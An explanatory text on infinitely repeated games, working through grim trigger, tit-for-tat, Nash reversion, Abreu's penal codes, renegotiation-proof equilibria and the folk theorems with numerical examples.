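Defection is the better action whatever the other player does, as in the original stage game. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and grim trigger prescribes it. Grim trigger passes the test in both cases, so two players using it are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium at δ = 3/4.

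The second case passes for any δ, since the future doesn't depend on what the players do. The threshold comes from the first case. Cooperating gives 2, and defecting gives 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ, so cooperation is optimal when

$$2 \ge 3 - 2\delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. The later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) in total, which outweighs the gain when δ is above 1/2. If δ is the chance that play continues, the expected length of the game has to be at least two rounds to deter defection. More generally, if mutual cooperation gives each player $x$ and a lone defector gets $y$, with the other payoffs still 1 and 0, δ must be at least $(y-x)/(y-1)$, according to exercise solutions from the University of Toronto. The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus the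 loss per round of punishment.

Passing the test does not mean that cooperation is safe. Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate in this round with probability $p$, and that grim trigger governs everything afterwards. Cooperating then gives $2p + \delta(1-p)$ and defecting gives $(3-2\delta)p + (1-p)$. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$p \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

At the threshold δ = 1/2, a player has to be certain that the other will cooperate. The required probability falls to 1/3 at δ = 3/4 and to 1/9 at δ = 0.9.

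Whether grim trigger is subgame perfect also depends on which of its two definitions the players use. If only the opponent's defection counts as a trigger, two players using this version are still in Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2. But suppose player 1 defects by mistake in round one while player 2 cooperates. Player 2 will then defect forever. Player 1 has seen no defection by player 2, so player 1's strategy is to cooperate in round two, get 0, and defect from round three on. This gives player 1 a discounted average payoff of δ from round two on, while defecting in round two as well would give 1. Player 1 therefore gains 1 − δ by changing one action, so the pair of strategies is not subgame perfect for any δ below 1, as Northwestern University shows.

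The University of Toronto solutions show that the injured player also has a reason to deviate. After the slip, player 2 can punish by defecting, which gives 3 in round two and 1 afterwards, for an average of 3 − 2δ. If player 2 ignores the slip and keeps cooperating, player 1 will have seen no defection and will cooperate too, so player 2 gets 2 in every round. This is better than punishing when δ is above 1/2. The patience that makes the threat strong enough to deter defection therefore also makes player 2 unwilling to carry it out.

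Ignoring the slip forever changes player 2's actions in infinitely many rounds. Since this is profitable, the one-shot deviation principle implies that some change in a single round is also profitable. For example, postponing the punishment by one round gives player 2 an average payoff of 1.625 at δ = 3/4, compared with 1.5 for punishing at once.

This reasoning assumes that player 2 expects player 1 to return to the original strategy after the slip. Every test of subgame perfection, including the one for tit-for-tat, relies on this assumption. The Toronto solutions add that the theory leaves out the possibility that player 2 reads the defection as a sign that player 1 was using some other strategy all along.

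### Tit-for-tat after every kind of history

A tit-for-tat player's next action depends only on the last round, so there are four kinds of history to check. The table gives the player's average payoff from following tit-for-tat, and from changing one action and then returning to tit-for-tat. The player's own action comes first in each history.

| Last round | Tit-for-tat prescribes | Payoff from following it | Payoff from one change | Following it is optimal if |
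|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C), or the start | C | 2 | 3/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| (C, D) | D | 3/(1 + δ) | 2 | δ ≤ 1/2 |
| (D, C) | C | 3δ/(1 + δ) | 1 | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| (D, D) | D | 1 | 3δ/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 1/2 |

The fractions arise because, after one player defects and the other cooperates, each copies the other's last action, so they swap roles every round. The player who defects first in this cycle gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which averages 3/(1 + δ). The other gets 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, which averages 3δ/(1 + δ).

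All four conditions hold together only at δ = 1/2. At δ = 3/4, a player whose opponent has just defected gets 1.71 by retaliating and 2 by cooperating. After mutual defection, the player gets 1 by continuing to defect and 1.29 by cooperating once, which starts the alternation.

The augmented stage game makes it clear why only one value of δ survives. With grim trigger, the continuation payoffs depend on whether anybody has ever defected, so there are two augmented games. With tit-for-tat they depend only on what the players do now, so the same augmented game applies after every history. At δ = 3/4 it is:

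| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.29, 1.71 |
| **Defect** | 1.71, 1.29 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the better action whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. But tit-for-tat prescribes each of the four action pairs after some history, so it is subgame perfect only if all four are equilibria of this game. That requires both players to be indifferent between their actions whatever the other does, which happens when 3/(1 + δ) = 2 and 3δ/(1 + δ) = 1. Both equations give δ = 1/2. Below that value defection is always better, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

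With other payoffs there may be no such δ. The University of Toronto solutions show that tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only if a lone defector's payoff $y$ is exactly 1 more than a mutual cooperator's payoff $x$, and δ = 1/$x$. The payoffs used here meet the first condition.

Tit-for-tat does better as a Nash equilibrium, because that test considers only deviations from the cooperative path. Northwestern University checks a player who defects forever, one who defects once and then cooperates, and one who defects for several rounds before cooperating again. None of them gains as long as δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 3/4, permanent defection averages 1.5 and defecting in every other round averages 1.71, both less than the 2 from cooperating. Tit-for-tat fails only off the path, in how players respond after someone has defected.

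A strategy can also fail on path, in which case a single calculation is enough to rule it out. The Toronto solutions consider players who open with C and from then on cooperate if both chose the same action in the last round, and defect if they chose different ones. Two such players return to cooperation two rounds after a slip, but defecting is still profitable at every δ below 1. A player who defects once gets 3 instead of 2 in that round and 1 instead of 2 in the next, after which both cooperate again, so the gain of 1 comes a round before the loss of 1. Sufficiently patient players could sustain cooperation with this strategy if the payoff from mutual cooperation were greater than the average of a lone defector's payoff and the mutual-defection payoff, but here both are 2.

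## Punishments that players are willing to carry out

Unlike always defecting, cooperation depends on threats. Each player must punish the other's defection, and must prefer to carry out the punishment once the defection has happened. In the version of grim trigger where only the opponent's defection triggers punishment, this second condition fails when δ > 1/2 because the injured player does better by ignoring the defection.

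One way to try to make players willing to punish is to threaten to punish anyone who doesn't. But someone must then carry out that further punishment, and may be just as reluctant.

### Punishing players who fail to punish

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, built equilibria on this regress for games without discounting. In these equilibria, the other players hold a deviator to the minmax payoff just long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating. They hold any player who refuses to punish to the minmax payoff long enough to make refusing unprofitable, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a game in which this construction fails if players discount the future at all.

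| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **B** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Here A is the better action whatever the other player does, so (A, A) is the one-shot equilibrium and players need no threats to sustain it. We test whether threats can hold the players to a worse path, where they play (A, A) in 55% of rounds and (B, B) in the rest, for an average payoff of 0.1 each. Neither player would want this path, but it shows what threats can enforce.

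A player who switches to A when the path calls for (B, B) gains 1. The opponent can hold that player to the minmax payoff of 0 by playing B. Ten rounds at 0 instead of 0.1 cancel the gain, but in each of those rounds the punisher gets −2 and could have had 1 by playing A. Without discounting, it takes a threat of 219 rounds at 0 to make the punisher comply, and a threat of 4,608 rounds to make the other player carry out the 219-round punishment. Each further threat must be about 21 times as long as the one before.

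With discounting, a longer punishment is not much harsher, because distant rounds count for little. At δ = 0.99, the punishment for the original deviation now has to last eleven rounds. A punisher who complies loses a discounted total of 20.9 in those rounds and gets back 9.0 after the return to the path, so complying is worth about −12. Refusing gives 1 immediately and at least 0 afterwards, whatever the threat. At a higher δ the chain gets further before it breaks, but Fudenberg and Maskin show that it breaks for every δ below 1.

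The solution is for both players to play B for two rounds after any deviation, then return to the path, and to restart the two rounds if anyone deviates during them. At δ = 0.99, the average payoff from the start of the punishment is 0.078. A player who refuses gets 0 in this round and then faces the same punishment, for an average payoff of 0.99 × 0.078. That is slightly less than complying gives, so nobody refuses, and the players need no further threats. Fudenberg and Maskin use this device to prove the two-player folk theorem, a result about which payoffs patient players can support.

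### Nash reversion

An older method, now called Nash reversion, avoids the regress. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game), Friedman (1971) has the players follow a target path until somebody deviates, then play a one-shot equilibrium forever. Friedman was concerned with Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that these strategies are also subgame perfect. Repeating a one-shot equilibrium after every history is itself an equilibrium of the repeated game, so no player gains by refusing to take part in the punishment.

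The threshold for δ comes from the same comparison as for grim trigger. Suppose the target path gives player $i$ the payoff $v_i$ in every round. Let $d_i$ be the most that player $i$ can get in one round by deviating from it, and $e_i$ the player's payoff in the one-shot equilibrium. Staying on the path is optimal when

$$v_i \ge (1-\delta)\,d_i + \delta\, e_i,$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{d_i - v_i}{d_i - e_i} \;=\; \frac{\text{gain in one round}}{\text{gain in one round} + \text{loss in each later round}}.$$

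In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this threshold is the 1/2 found for grim trigger. If the loss per round of punishment were only a ninth of the gain from deviating, δ would have to be at least 0.9. When the players' payoffs differ, each player has a separate threshold, and δ must reach the highest of them.

Punishing deviations by returning to the one-shot equilibrium works only if every player gets more on the target path than in that equilibrium, since otherwise somebody would welcome the punishment. This excludes some outcomes, such as Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a market with two firms, in which a leader produces a large quantity and the other firm adjusts to it and earns less than in the one-shot equilibrium.

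In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no punishment could do better than reverting to mutual defection, because it already holds each player to the minmax payoff and no equilibrium can give a player less. Ray's *Repeated Games* concludes that Nash reversion can support every subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome of this game. Below δ = 1/2, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

### Price competition among n firms

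Ray also applies Nash reversion to firms that compete on price. Each of $n$ firms can produce any quantity at a cost of $c$ per unit. The firm with the lowest price serves the whole market, and firms that tie for the lowest price share it equally. With two or more firms, all of them make zero profit in any one-shot equilibrium, because a firm sharing the market at a price above cost could take all of it by charging a little less.

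Suppose the firms agree on a price between cost and the monopoly price, and let π be the total profit at that price. Each firm earns π/n per round. A firm that undercuts slightly earns almost π for one round and nothing afterwards. The gain is π(n − 1)/n and the loss in each later round is π/n, so the threshold is

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{(n-1)/n}{(n-1)/n + 1/n} \;=\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Two firms need δ ≥ 1/2, three need δ ≥ 2/3 and ten need δ ≥ 0.9. These thresholds don't depend on the profit π, so two firms that are too impatient to sustain the monopoly price can't sustain a lower collusive price either.

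Prices above the monopoly price are harder to sustain, because a firm that deviates will cut its price to the monopoly level. Suppose demand is 10 minus the price and each unit costs 2. The monopoly price is then 6, with a total profit of 4 × 4 = 16. Prices of 4 and 8 both give a total profit of 12, or 6 for each of two firms. A firm that undercuts a price of 4 earns almost 12, which gives the usual threshold of 1/2. A firm that deviates from a price of 8 earns 16, so it gains 10 and the threshold is 10/16 = 5/8.

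A firm can always avoid losses by charging a price at which nobody buys from it, so no punishment can push its profit below zero over time. Reversion already reduces profit to zero, leaving the firms with no harsher threat if δ is too low for reversion to work. Reversion is not usually the harshest punishment. When firms choose quantities instead of prices, for example, they typically still make a profit in the one-shot equilibrium, and a harsher punishment may be credible.

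### Abreu's penal codes

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that $n + 1$ paths are enough to find out what $n$ players can sustain with the harshest credible threats, without specifying a separate response to every possible deviation, to every deviation from that response, and so on. A path is an infinite sequence of action combinations, one for each round. The players begin on an initial path, and there is one punishment path for each player. Whenever one player alone departs from the current path, everyone moves to the start of that player's punishment path, so a player who departs from their own punishment restarts it. Simultaneous departures by two or more players have no effect. Abreu calls this a simple strategy profile. The strategies of two grim-trigger players form such a profile, with mutual cooperation as the initial path and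 permanent mutual defection as the punishment path for either player.

Abreu proved that if a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium produces a path, then a subgame-perfect simple strategy profile produces it too. The proof uses, for each player, the equilibrium that gives that player the lowest payoff.

1. Take any subgame-perfect equilibrium and suppose that player $i$ deviates. Whatever the players do next is itself an equilibrium of the remaining game, so it gives player $i$ at least $w_i$, the payoff in player $i$'s worst equilibrium.
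2. Replace that response with player $i$'s worst equilibrium. Deviating is now no more attractive than before, and payoffs on the path have not changed.
3. The path of the worst equilibrium is an equilibrium path as well, so step 2 also applies to deviations from the punishment.

The proof needs a worst equilibrium to exist, and with discounting it does. Abreu calls the collection of these worst paths an optimal penal code. With such a code, a path is sustainable exactly when, in every round $t$ and for every player $i$,

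$$v_i(t) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,d_i(a^t) + \delta\, w_i,$$

where $v_i(t)$ is the player's average payoff from round $t$ on if nobody deviates, and $d_i(a^t)$ is the most the player could get in that round by deviating.

The punishment therefore depends only on who deviated, not on what they did. A threat that deters the most tempting deviation also deters less tempting ones, and players lose nothing by threatening a drastic response to a minor offence that nobody will commit. Abreu contrasts this with games without discounting, where the punishment may have to depend on the offence. In the chain of 10, 219 and 4,608 rounds, for example, each length is tailored to the refusal before it.

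### Three levels of output

Ray works through a small game from Abreu that resembles a market in which two firms each choose low, medium or high output (L, M or H).

| | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **M** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **H** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The one-shot equilibrium is (M, M), where each firm gets 7. The minmax payoff is 0, because the best response to H is L. Both firms would like to keep to (L, L), but either can get 15 by deviating to M.

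**Nash reversion.** A deviation gains 5 now and loses 3 in every later round, so cooperation holds for δ ≥ 5/8.

**One round of mutual high output.** After any deviation both firms choose H once and then return to (L, L). If either refuses to choose H, they start the punishment again. The average payoff from the start of the punishment is

$$p = -15(1-\delta) + 10\delta = 25\delta - 15.$$

A firm that refuses gets at most 0 in that round and then faces the same punishment, so complying is optimal when $p \ge \delta p$, or equivalently $p \ge 0$, which requires δ ≥ 3/5. Deviating from (L, L) is then also unprofitable, since $15(1-\delta) + \delta p$ is at most 10 whenever δ ≥ 1/5. MIT OpenCourseWare calls such strategies "Carrot & Stick". The firms accept the punishment round because refusing would delay the return to cooperation.

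**A punishment for the deviator alone.** Below 3/5, mutual high output is too painful for either firm to accept. The firms can instead treat the deviator and the other firm differently. In the first round of the punishment, the deviator chooses M and the other firm H, for payoffs of −4 and 5. In every later round, the deviator chooses L and the other firm M, for 3 and 15. The deviator's average payoff is

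$$p = -4(1-\delta) + 3\delta = 7\delta - 4.$$

There are several possible deviations to check:

- In the first round, the deviator could choose L and get 0, then face the punishment again. Complying is optimal if $p \ge 0$, so δ must be at least 4/7.
- In a later round, the deviator could choose M and get 7. Complying requires $3 \ge 7(1-\delta) + \delta p$, which simplifies to $(7\delta - 4)(1 - \delta) \ge 0$ and again gives δ ≥ 4/7.
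- The punishing firm could get 7 instead of 5 in the first round, but would then lose the 15 per round that follows and become the target itself. Complying is clearly better at δ ≥ 4/7.
- On the original path, $10 \ge 15(1-\delta) + \delta p$ also holds at these values of δ.

Cooperation therefore holds for δ ≥ 4/7.

**Permanent high output against the deviator.** A punishment in Ray's notes lowers the threshold again. The deviator chooses L and the other firm chooses H forever, for payoffs of 0 and 7 per period. L is the deviator's best response to H, so it has no reason to switch. The punishing firm could get 15 for one period by switching to M, but it would then be held to 0 forever, so it complies if 7 ≥ 15(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 8/15.

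| Response to a deviation | Deviator's average payoff | The same at δ = 5/8 | Cooperation holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (M, M) forever | 7 | 7 | δ ≥ 5/8 = 0.625 |
| (H, H) once, then (L, L) | 25δ − 15 | 0.625 | δ ≥ 3/5 = 0.6 |
| M against H once, then L against M | 7δ − 4 | 0.375 | δ ≥ 4/7 ≈ 0.571 |
| L against H forever | 0 | 0 | δ ≥ 8/15 ≈ 0.533 |

The temptation to deviate from (L, L) sets the threshold for δ only under Nash reversion. A punishment certain to give the deviator a payoff of 0 would deter that deviation at any δ of at least 1/3. In the other three cases, the threshold is the lowest δ at which every player is willing to go along with the punishment.

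Every punishment path in such an equilibrium is also an equilibrium path. The firms could start the game on the last one, with one of them getting 0 in every round, 7 less than in the one-shot equilibrium. Ray remarks that the theory was meant to explain cooperation but also "explains" why players might do worse than if they had never been able to respond to each other.

### Where simple punishments are not enough

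Abreu's result depends on the players moving simultaneously within each round. In *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, Mailath, Nocke and White (2015) show that it can fail when they move in turn. In their example, which can be read as a story about market entry, the first player either stays out or enters with one of two products. Staying out gives the first player 0 and the second 11. Entering with product R gives each player 3. If the first player enters with product M, the second can acquiesce, which gives each player 6, or fight, which gives the first player 1 and the second 5. The players then play a coordination game whose equilibria give each of them 6, 4 or 2.

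They can keep the first player out by playing the equilibrium that pays 6 if that player stays out, the one that pays 4 after a fight over M, and the one that pays 2 after anything else. The second player then fights over M, since 5 + 4 is more than 6 + 2. Staying out gives the first player 6 in total, and either kind of entry gives 5. The two kinds of entry must lead to different equilibria. If a fight over M led to the equilibrium that pays 2, the second player would get only 7 from fighting and would acquiesce. If entry with R led to the one that pays 4, the first player would get 7 from it and would enter. In a game like this, a player who can punish within the round needs a reward for doing so, and that reward also raises the deviator's payoff.

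Punishments that involve lotteries raise a different problem. A player randomizes willingly only when the actions in the lottery are equally good for them, and future rewards that make the actions equally good at one δ may not do so at another. Cavounidis and colleagues want strategies that stay optimal at every sufficiently high δ, so they have to use punishments in which those actions give the punisher the same payoff in the current round. This rules out some lotteries as threats, which changes the minmax payoff.

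### Would the players cancel the punishment?

Two grim-trigger players who have stopped cooperating get 1 each per round, though both know they could get 2. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but both would gain by changing together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk would agree to do so. After a defection, one of them might propose to overlook it and keep cooperating. If they believed beforehand that cooperation was sustainable, a single defection gives them no reason to stop believing it. But if both players expect to be forgiven, the threat of punishment no longer deters them from defecting.

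Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes with the same title, shows the problem in two rounds.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without discounting, the players can start with (A, A), then play (B, B) if both complied and (C, C) if not. Complying gives 4 + 3 = 7 and deviating gives 5 + 1 = 6. But after a deviation, both players prefer (B, B) to (C, C). If they will always agree on (B, B) in the second round, deviating gives 5 + 3 = 8, so they can't sustain (A, A) in the first. They then play (B, B) twice and get 3 + 3 = 6 each, 1 less than if they were sure to carry out the punishment.

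Farrell and Maskin question the assumption that players don't talk again after the game begins. They argue that economists usually focus on the best equilibria, which already presupposes a negotiation at the start. If players can negotiate then, it is hard to see why they couldn't do so later.

Farrell and Maskin's remedy is to consider only equilibria in which no possible continuation is better for both players than another. They call these equilibria weakly renegotiation-proof. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. Grim trigger does not meet it, because one of its continuations gives each player 2 and another gives each player 1. Always defecting does meet it, because it has only one continuation payoff, so the criterion does not by itself select a good equilibrium.

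Cooperation can survive if the punishment benefits the punisher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that after a lone defection the defector must cooperate for one round while the other player defects, and that both then return to cooperation. If the defector refuses, the obligation carries over to the next round. The punisher gets 3 and then 2 per round, an average of 3 − δ, which is more than 2, and so has no wish to cancel. The defector gets 0 and then 2 per round, an average of 2δ. Accepting this beats defecting again when

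$$2\delta \ge (1-\delta) + \delta \cdot 2\delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The original defection gains 1 and loses 2 in the next round, so it is also unprofitable for δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as with grim trigger. At δ = 3/4, the continuation payoffs are 2 for each player during cooperation. After a defection, they are 1.5 for the defector and 2.25 for the punisher. No pair of payoffs is better for both players than another.

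Joseph Farrell originally conjectured that only constant defection would survive renegotiation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A review of Eric van Damme's note *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* calls the conjecture "spectacularly wrong". In their reply to van Damme, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin accept the correction but add that renegotiation does restrict collusion in most games.

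How much weak renegotiation-proofness restricts equilibrium payoffs depends on whether one player can suffer while the other profits. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms with no costs that face a market price of 2 minus their total output. If the firms are patient and cannot renegotiate, they can divide the monopoly profit in any proportion that gives both a positive share. Under weak renegotiation-proofness, each must get more than a ninth of it. If the firms compete on price, each must get almost a third, and the punishments must involve random prices. In a version of stone-scissors-paper where a win gives 1 and a loss or tie gives 0, the only weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium repeats the one-shot equilibrium, which gives each player an average of 1/3. Patient players could otherwise take turns winning and average about 1/2.

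None of the four punishments in the three-output game is weakly renegotiation-proof. If the punishment is (M, M), (H, H) or permanent high output, both firms would prefer to return to (L, L). If it begins with M against H, both would prefer to skip the first round. A weakly renegotiation-proof punishment has the deviator choose L against M once, earning 3 while the other firm earns 15, before both return to (L, L). The deviator gains 5 by deviating and loses 7 one round later, so δ must be at least 5/7, compared with 8/15 when the firms cannot renegotiate.

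### Replies to the renegotiation objection

Pearce and others have questioned whether players would, or could, renegotiate in this way. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (Pearce 1987), a proposal to switch to a new equilibrium fails if the new equilibrium is itself open to the same proposal after some history. This rules out the simplest attack on grim trigger, a proposal to start it afresh after a defection. Players who would do that once would do it again after the next defection, so their threat to punish it is not credible. Grim trigger is still vulnerable to a proposal to switch to the equilibrium in which the defector makes amends, because the punisher in that equilibrium never wants to start afresh.

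Other replies rely on social norms. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Geir Asheim in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. Suppose two players agree to cancel the punishment of player 1. Player 2 can then cheat and insist on the original agreement. Under that agreement, both players deviated from the punishment, and simultaneous deviations go unpunished. Player 1 foresees this and does not agree to the cancellation.

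Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, model negotiation explicitly. After each round, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or refuses. Proposals are moves in the game, so the players can punish someone for making one and reward someone for refusing one. For example, patient players in a Prisoner's Dilemma might be in a punishment phase worth 1.2 each, and player 1 might consider proposing a return to cooperation at 2 each. If a refusal would lead to a continuation that gives player 1 1.1 and player 2 2.4, player 2 would refuse, so player 1 does better by not proposing. The punishment continues although both players would prefer to cooperate. Safronov and Strulovici compare the reward for refusing to rewarding someone who exposes a bribe.

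This defence has a limit, because a player can always propose the outcome that the other player likes best, and no reward for refusing could be better than that. When players are patient and get frequent chances to propose, each must therefore get at least their payoff at the other's favourite outcome, and at least their minmax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the first requirement adds nothing to the second, since a player gets 0 at the other's favourite outcome and the minmax payoff is 1. In the three-output game it rules out holding a deviator to 0 forever, because each firm gets 3 when the other gets its maximum of 15. If both players have the same favourite outcome, only that outcome meets this condition.

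## Which payoffs repeated play can support

The threat of punishment can keep players' payoffs above or below those of every one-shot equilibrium, but no Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives a player less than their minmax payoff.

To prove this, take any Nash equilibrium, with or without lotteries, and any player $i$. After each history $h$, the other players' strategies prescribe lotteries $\alpha_{-i}(h)$. Player $i$ could choose a best reply to those lotteries in every round and ignore the effect on later play. The expected payoff in each round would then be

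$$\max_{a_i} g_i(a_i, \alpha_{-i}(h)) \;\ge\; \underline{v}_i,$$

because the minmax payoff $\underline{v}_i$ is the smallest value this maximum can take. A plan that gives at least $\underline{v}_i$ in every round also averages at least $\underline{v}_i$, and player $i$'s equilibrium strategy must do at least as well as that plan. Sorin shows that the argument works for finite, discounted and undiscounted games. With three or more players it assumes that the opponents randomize independently. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that opponents who share a random signal hidden from player $i$ may be able to push $i$ lower.

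Payoffs must also be feasible, meaning that they are a weighted average of stage-game payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every feasible pair lies in the quadrilateral with corners (2, 2), (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). Requiring that each player get at least 1 leaves a smaller quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). No equilibrium can therefore give a player more than 2.5, because the other player would get less than 1.

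Players can reach payoffs between the corners of the feasible set by switching between combinations of actions over time. Sorin notes that $n$ players can reach every feasible payoff exactly in this way if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Players who randomize independently cannot always reach these payoffs. In Ali's example, two former lovers choose between two concerts and want above all to avoid each other. They get 0 if they meet. Otherwise, the one at the better concert gets 3 and the other gets 1. If each tosses a coin, they meet half the time and average 1 each, but by taking turns they average close to 2 each when δ is high. Many proofs assume a public lottery, a random draw that everyone sees before each round.

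### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two minmax payoffs add up to zero. In an equilibrium of the repeated game, each player's average payoff is at least their minmax payoff, and since the two averages also add up to zero, neither can be higher. Repetition therefore cannot change the equilibrium payoffs, whatever the horizon or discount factor. This assumes that both players know the payoffs. If only one does, the average payoffs can depend on the number of rounds, because a player who uses private information also reveals it.

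The one-shot equilibrium of a zero-sum game sometimes determines the repeated-game strategies as well as the payoff. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only one-shot equilibrium is for both to choose each side with probability 1/2. If player 1 favoured heads in round one of the repeated game, player 2 could show tails in that round and toss a fair coin in every later one. Player 2 would then average more than 0, which is impossible in equilibrium. The same argument rules out any other bias by either player, so both must toss fair coins in round one. All four outcomes then occur with positive probability, and the argument applies again after each of them. Every history is therefore on path, and the strategies are fully determined. When a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes,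 the payoff is still determined but some off-path instructions are not.

### The folk theorems

In most games, many payoffs are feasible and above the minmax level. The folk theorems show that patient players can sustain these payoffs. The theorems differ in which equilibrium concept they use and how players punish. One of Ali's examples shows these differences. Ann chooses the row and Bob the column.

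| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 5, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **D** | 6, 2 | 0, −10 |

The one-shot equilibrium is (D, L). Bob would prefer (U, L), where Ann gets 5 instead of 6.

According to the oldest folk theorem, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium if the discount factor δ is high enough. The players follow a path with the desired payoffs, and if one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. In the example, Bob threatens to play R forever, which would leave Ann with 0. She complies if 5 ≥ 6(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/6. But Bob would lose 10 in every round if he carried out the threat, so these strategies are not subgame perfect.

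Friedman's theorem relies on Nash reversion, so its equilibria are subgame perfect. But it covers only payoffs that are better for every player than some one-shot equilibrium. It therefore does not cover (5, 5), which gives Ann less than the 6 she gets from (D, L).

Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, showed that without discounting every payoff covered by the Nash version is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. Sorin gives a short proof for players who care only about their long-run average. If someone deviates in round $n$, the others punish until the deviator's average so far is within $1/n$ of the target, and then everyone returns to the path. Punishing for finitely many rounds does not change the punishers' long-run average, so Bob neither gains nor loses by playing R for a while, and he is willing to punish only because he is indifferent. If players also care about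 gains that last finitely many rounds, they need the chain of ever longer punishments described earlier.

With discounting, Bob does mind a single round at −10. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in two-player games the full result still holds if δ is high enough. Their proof uses the restarting punishment described earlier, in which the players minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds. In Ali's game one round of (D, R) is enough. At the start of the punishment Bob's average payoff is

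$$-10(1-\delta) + 5\delta = 15\delta - 10.$$

If Bob refuses and plays L, he gets 2 and then faces the same punishment again. Complying is optimal when 15δ − 10 ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 4/5. Ann gets 0 against R whatever she does, so she can't gain by refusing either. On the path, she could deviate and get 6 once, but she would then expect only 5δ, so deviating is unprofitable when δ ≥ 1/5. Patient players can therefore sustain (5, 5) with a credible threat, but this requires δ ≥ 4/5, compared with δ ≥ 1/6 for the threat that Bob would not carry out.

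These theorems require payoffs strictly above the minmax level. Sorin describes a game by Forges, Mertens and Neyman that shows what can happen at that level. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match, player 2 gets 1 if they don't, and a third player, who makes no choice, gets 1 if both show tails. Alternating between two tails and a mismatch would give all three players about 1/2. But the first two players always share a total of 1 and have minmax payoffs of 1/2 each, so they must toss fair coins in every round, as in the zero-sum game. The third player then averages 1/4, for every δ below 1. Without discounting, the players can sustain the alternation, because a one-time gain doesn't affect the long-run average.

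### Three or more players

Two players can always punish each other at the same time, but three or more may not be able to. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, three players each choose one of two actions, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

Each player's minmax payoff is 0, because the other two can choose different actions. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, however patient they are:

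1. In any round, each player chooses the first action with some probability. Of three probabilities, at least two must be on the same side of 1/2 (or equal to it).
2. The third player can join those two by choosing the action they favour. Both choose it with probability at least 1/2, so all three match with probability at least 1/4.
3. Let $w$ be the lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the player from step 2 can get at least 1/4 now and at least $w$ afterwards, so $w \ge (1-\delta)/4 + \delta w$, which means that $w \ge 1/4$.

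Punishing one player in this game means punishing everyone, and some player can always make the punishment less severe. The others can't reward the punishers for carrying it out, because the deviator would get the same reward.

Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases with a full-dimensionality condition. The feasible payoffs of $n$ players must fill $n$ dimensions, so with three players they must form a solid rather than a flat surface or a line. Under this condition, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minmax payoff can be supported in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if players are patient enough. After a deviation, the others hold the deviator to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds. Play then moves to a path that gives everyone except the deviator a small permanent bonus. Punishers cooperate because any who refuse lose the bonus and are punished next.

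Punishing may lower a player's payoff, but only for a few rounds, while the bonus lasts forever. Suppose that no payoff is more than 3 away from a player's minmax payoff, and that the target gives everyone 1 more than their minmax payoff. By a rough calculation from the proof in Ray's *Repeated Games*, three rounds of punishment and a bonus of 0.1 then deter every deviation if δ is at least 0.996. With a bonus of 0.05, the same proof needs a δ of about 0.998.

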